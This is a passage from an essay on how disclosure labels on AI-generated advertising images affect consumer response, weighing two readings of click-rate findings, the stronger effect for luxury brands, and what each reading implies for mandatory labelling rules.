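AI labels may be especially damaging in cosmetics advertisements. A shopper looking at a shampoo advertisement wants to know what the shampoo does to hair, and an AI-generated image can't show that. The effect seems to vary with what is for sale. *When AI Doesn't Sell Prada* (2025), a paper in the Advertising Research Foundation's journal, reports one field test and two laboratory studies in which people responded worse to luxury advertisements that disclosed AI-generated imagery. According to the JAR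 Inside the Research Podcast, which interviewed the researchers, mainstream brands didn't suffer the same damage. People thought the luxury advertisements had taken little effort and were less authentic, and very creative AI images softened the reaction. Someone who pays $2,000 for a handbag is partly paying for craftsmanship, so signs of low effort matter more than they would for washing-up liquid.

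### Two readings of the same figures

These results could mean that the public dislikes images that look AI-generated or are labeled as such, but has little against other AI images. People on Taboola's sites clicked on AI images about as often as on human-made ones, and more often when the AI images didn't look like AI. The images that did worst were human-made but looked like AI. If so, someone who says she hates AI advertisements mostly means the obvious ones, and dislikes the rest only once she is told they are AI-generated.

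The other reading is that advertisers profit from using AI-generated images that many viewers would refuse if they knew about them. The same woman may have clicked on an AI-generated picture of a gazebo last week because nobody gave her a chance to object. On this reading, the fall in clicks after disclosure is the best available measure of what viewers want, because it is the only one taken when they knew the images were AI-generated.

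On both readings, unlabelled AI images work and labels put people off. The dispute is over whether that reaction is reasonable. It could resemble the wine drinker's preference for an expensive price tag, or it could reflect reasonable doubts about the product, the treatment of artists or the company's honesty. Click data doesn't show people's reasons. The results for luxury brands suggest that neither reading is right for every product, since the label mattered most where buyers had more reason to care how the picture was made.

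If the first reading is right, requiring a label on every AI advertisement would do some harm for little benefit, driving people away from pictures they like and accurately shown products. Small businesses could lose the most, because Exner and colleagues found that smaller advertisers gained relatively more from AI images. It would make more sense to require labels only where the picture could mislead, such as generated skin in an advertisement for face cream.

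If the second reading is right, the lost clicks are an intended effect of the label. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* warns policymakers that disclosure could hurt businesses, but an ingredient list can also hurt a business by telling customers what is in its food. MBI Deep Dives, an investor newsletter, argues that viewers have no more need to know that an ad used AI than to know whether its designer used Adobe or Canva. That comparison is weak because nobody has shown that the words "made with Canva" would reduce an ad's clicks by a third. If a fact changes so many customers' decisions, they evidently consider it important, whether or not they should.

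The 31.5% figure is also a poor predictor of the effect of a general labelling rule. Most AI advertisements at the time of the study carried no notice, so a labelled one stood out and looked suspicious. If half of all banners carried the same label, people might stop noticing it, as many have with cookie notices. Or they might start to avoid AI advertisements systematically, which they can't do now.

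Advertisers are unlikely to label AI images voluntarily. A cosmetics company that does so may lose about a third of its clicks to rivals that use the same tools without saying so, so even a manager who believes customers should know has a good reason to wait until labels are required for everyone.
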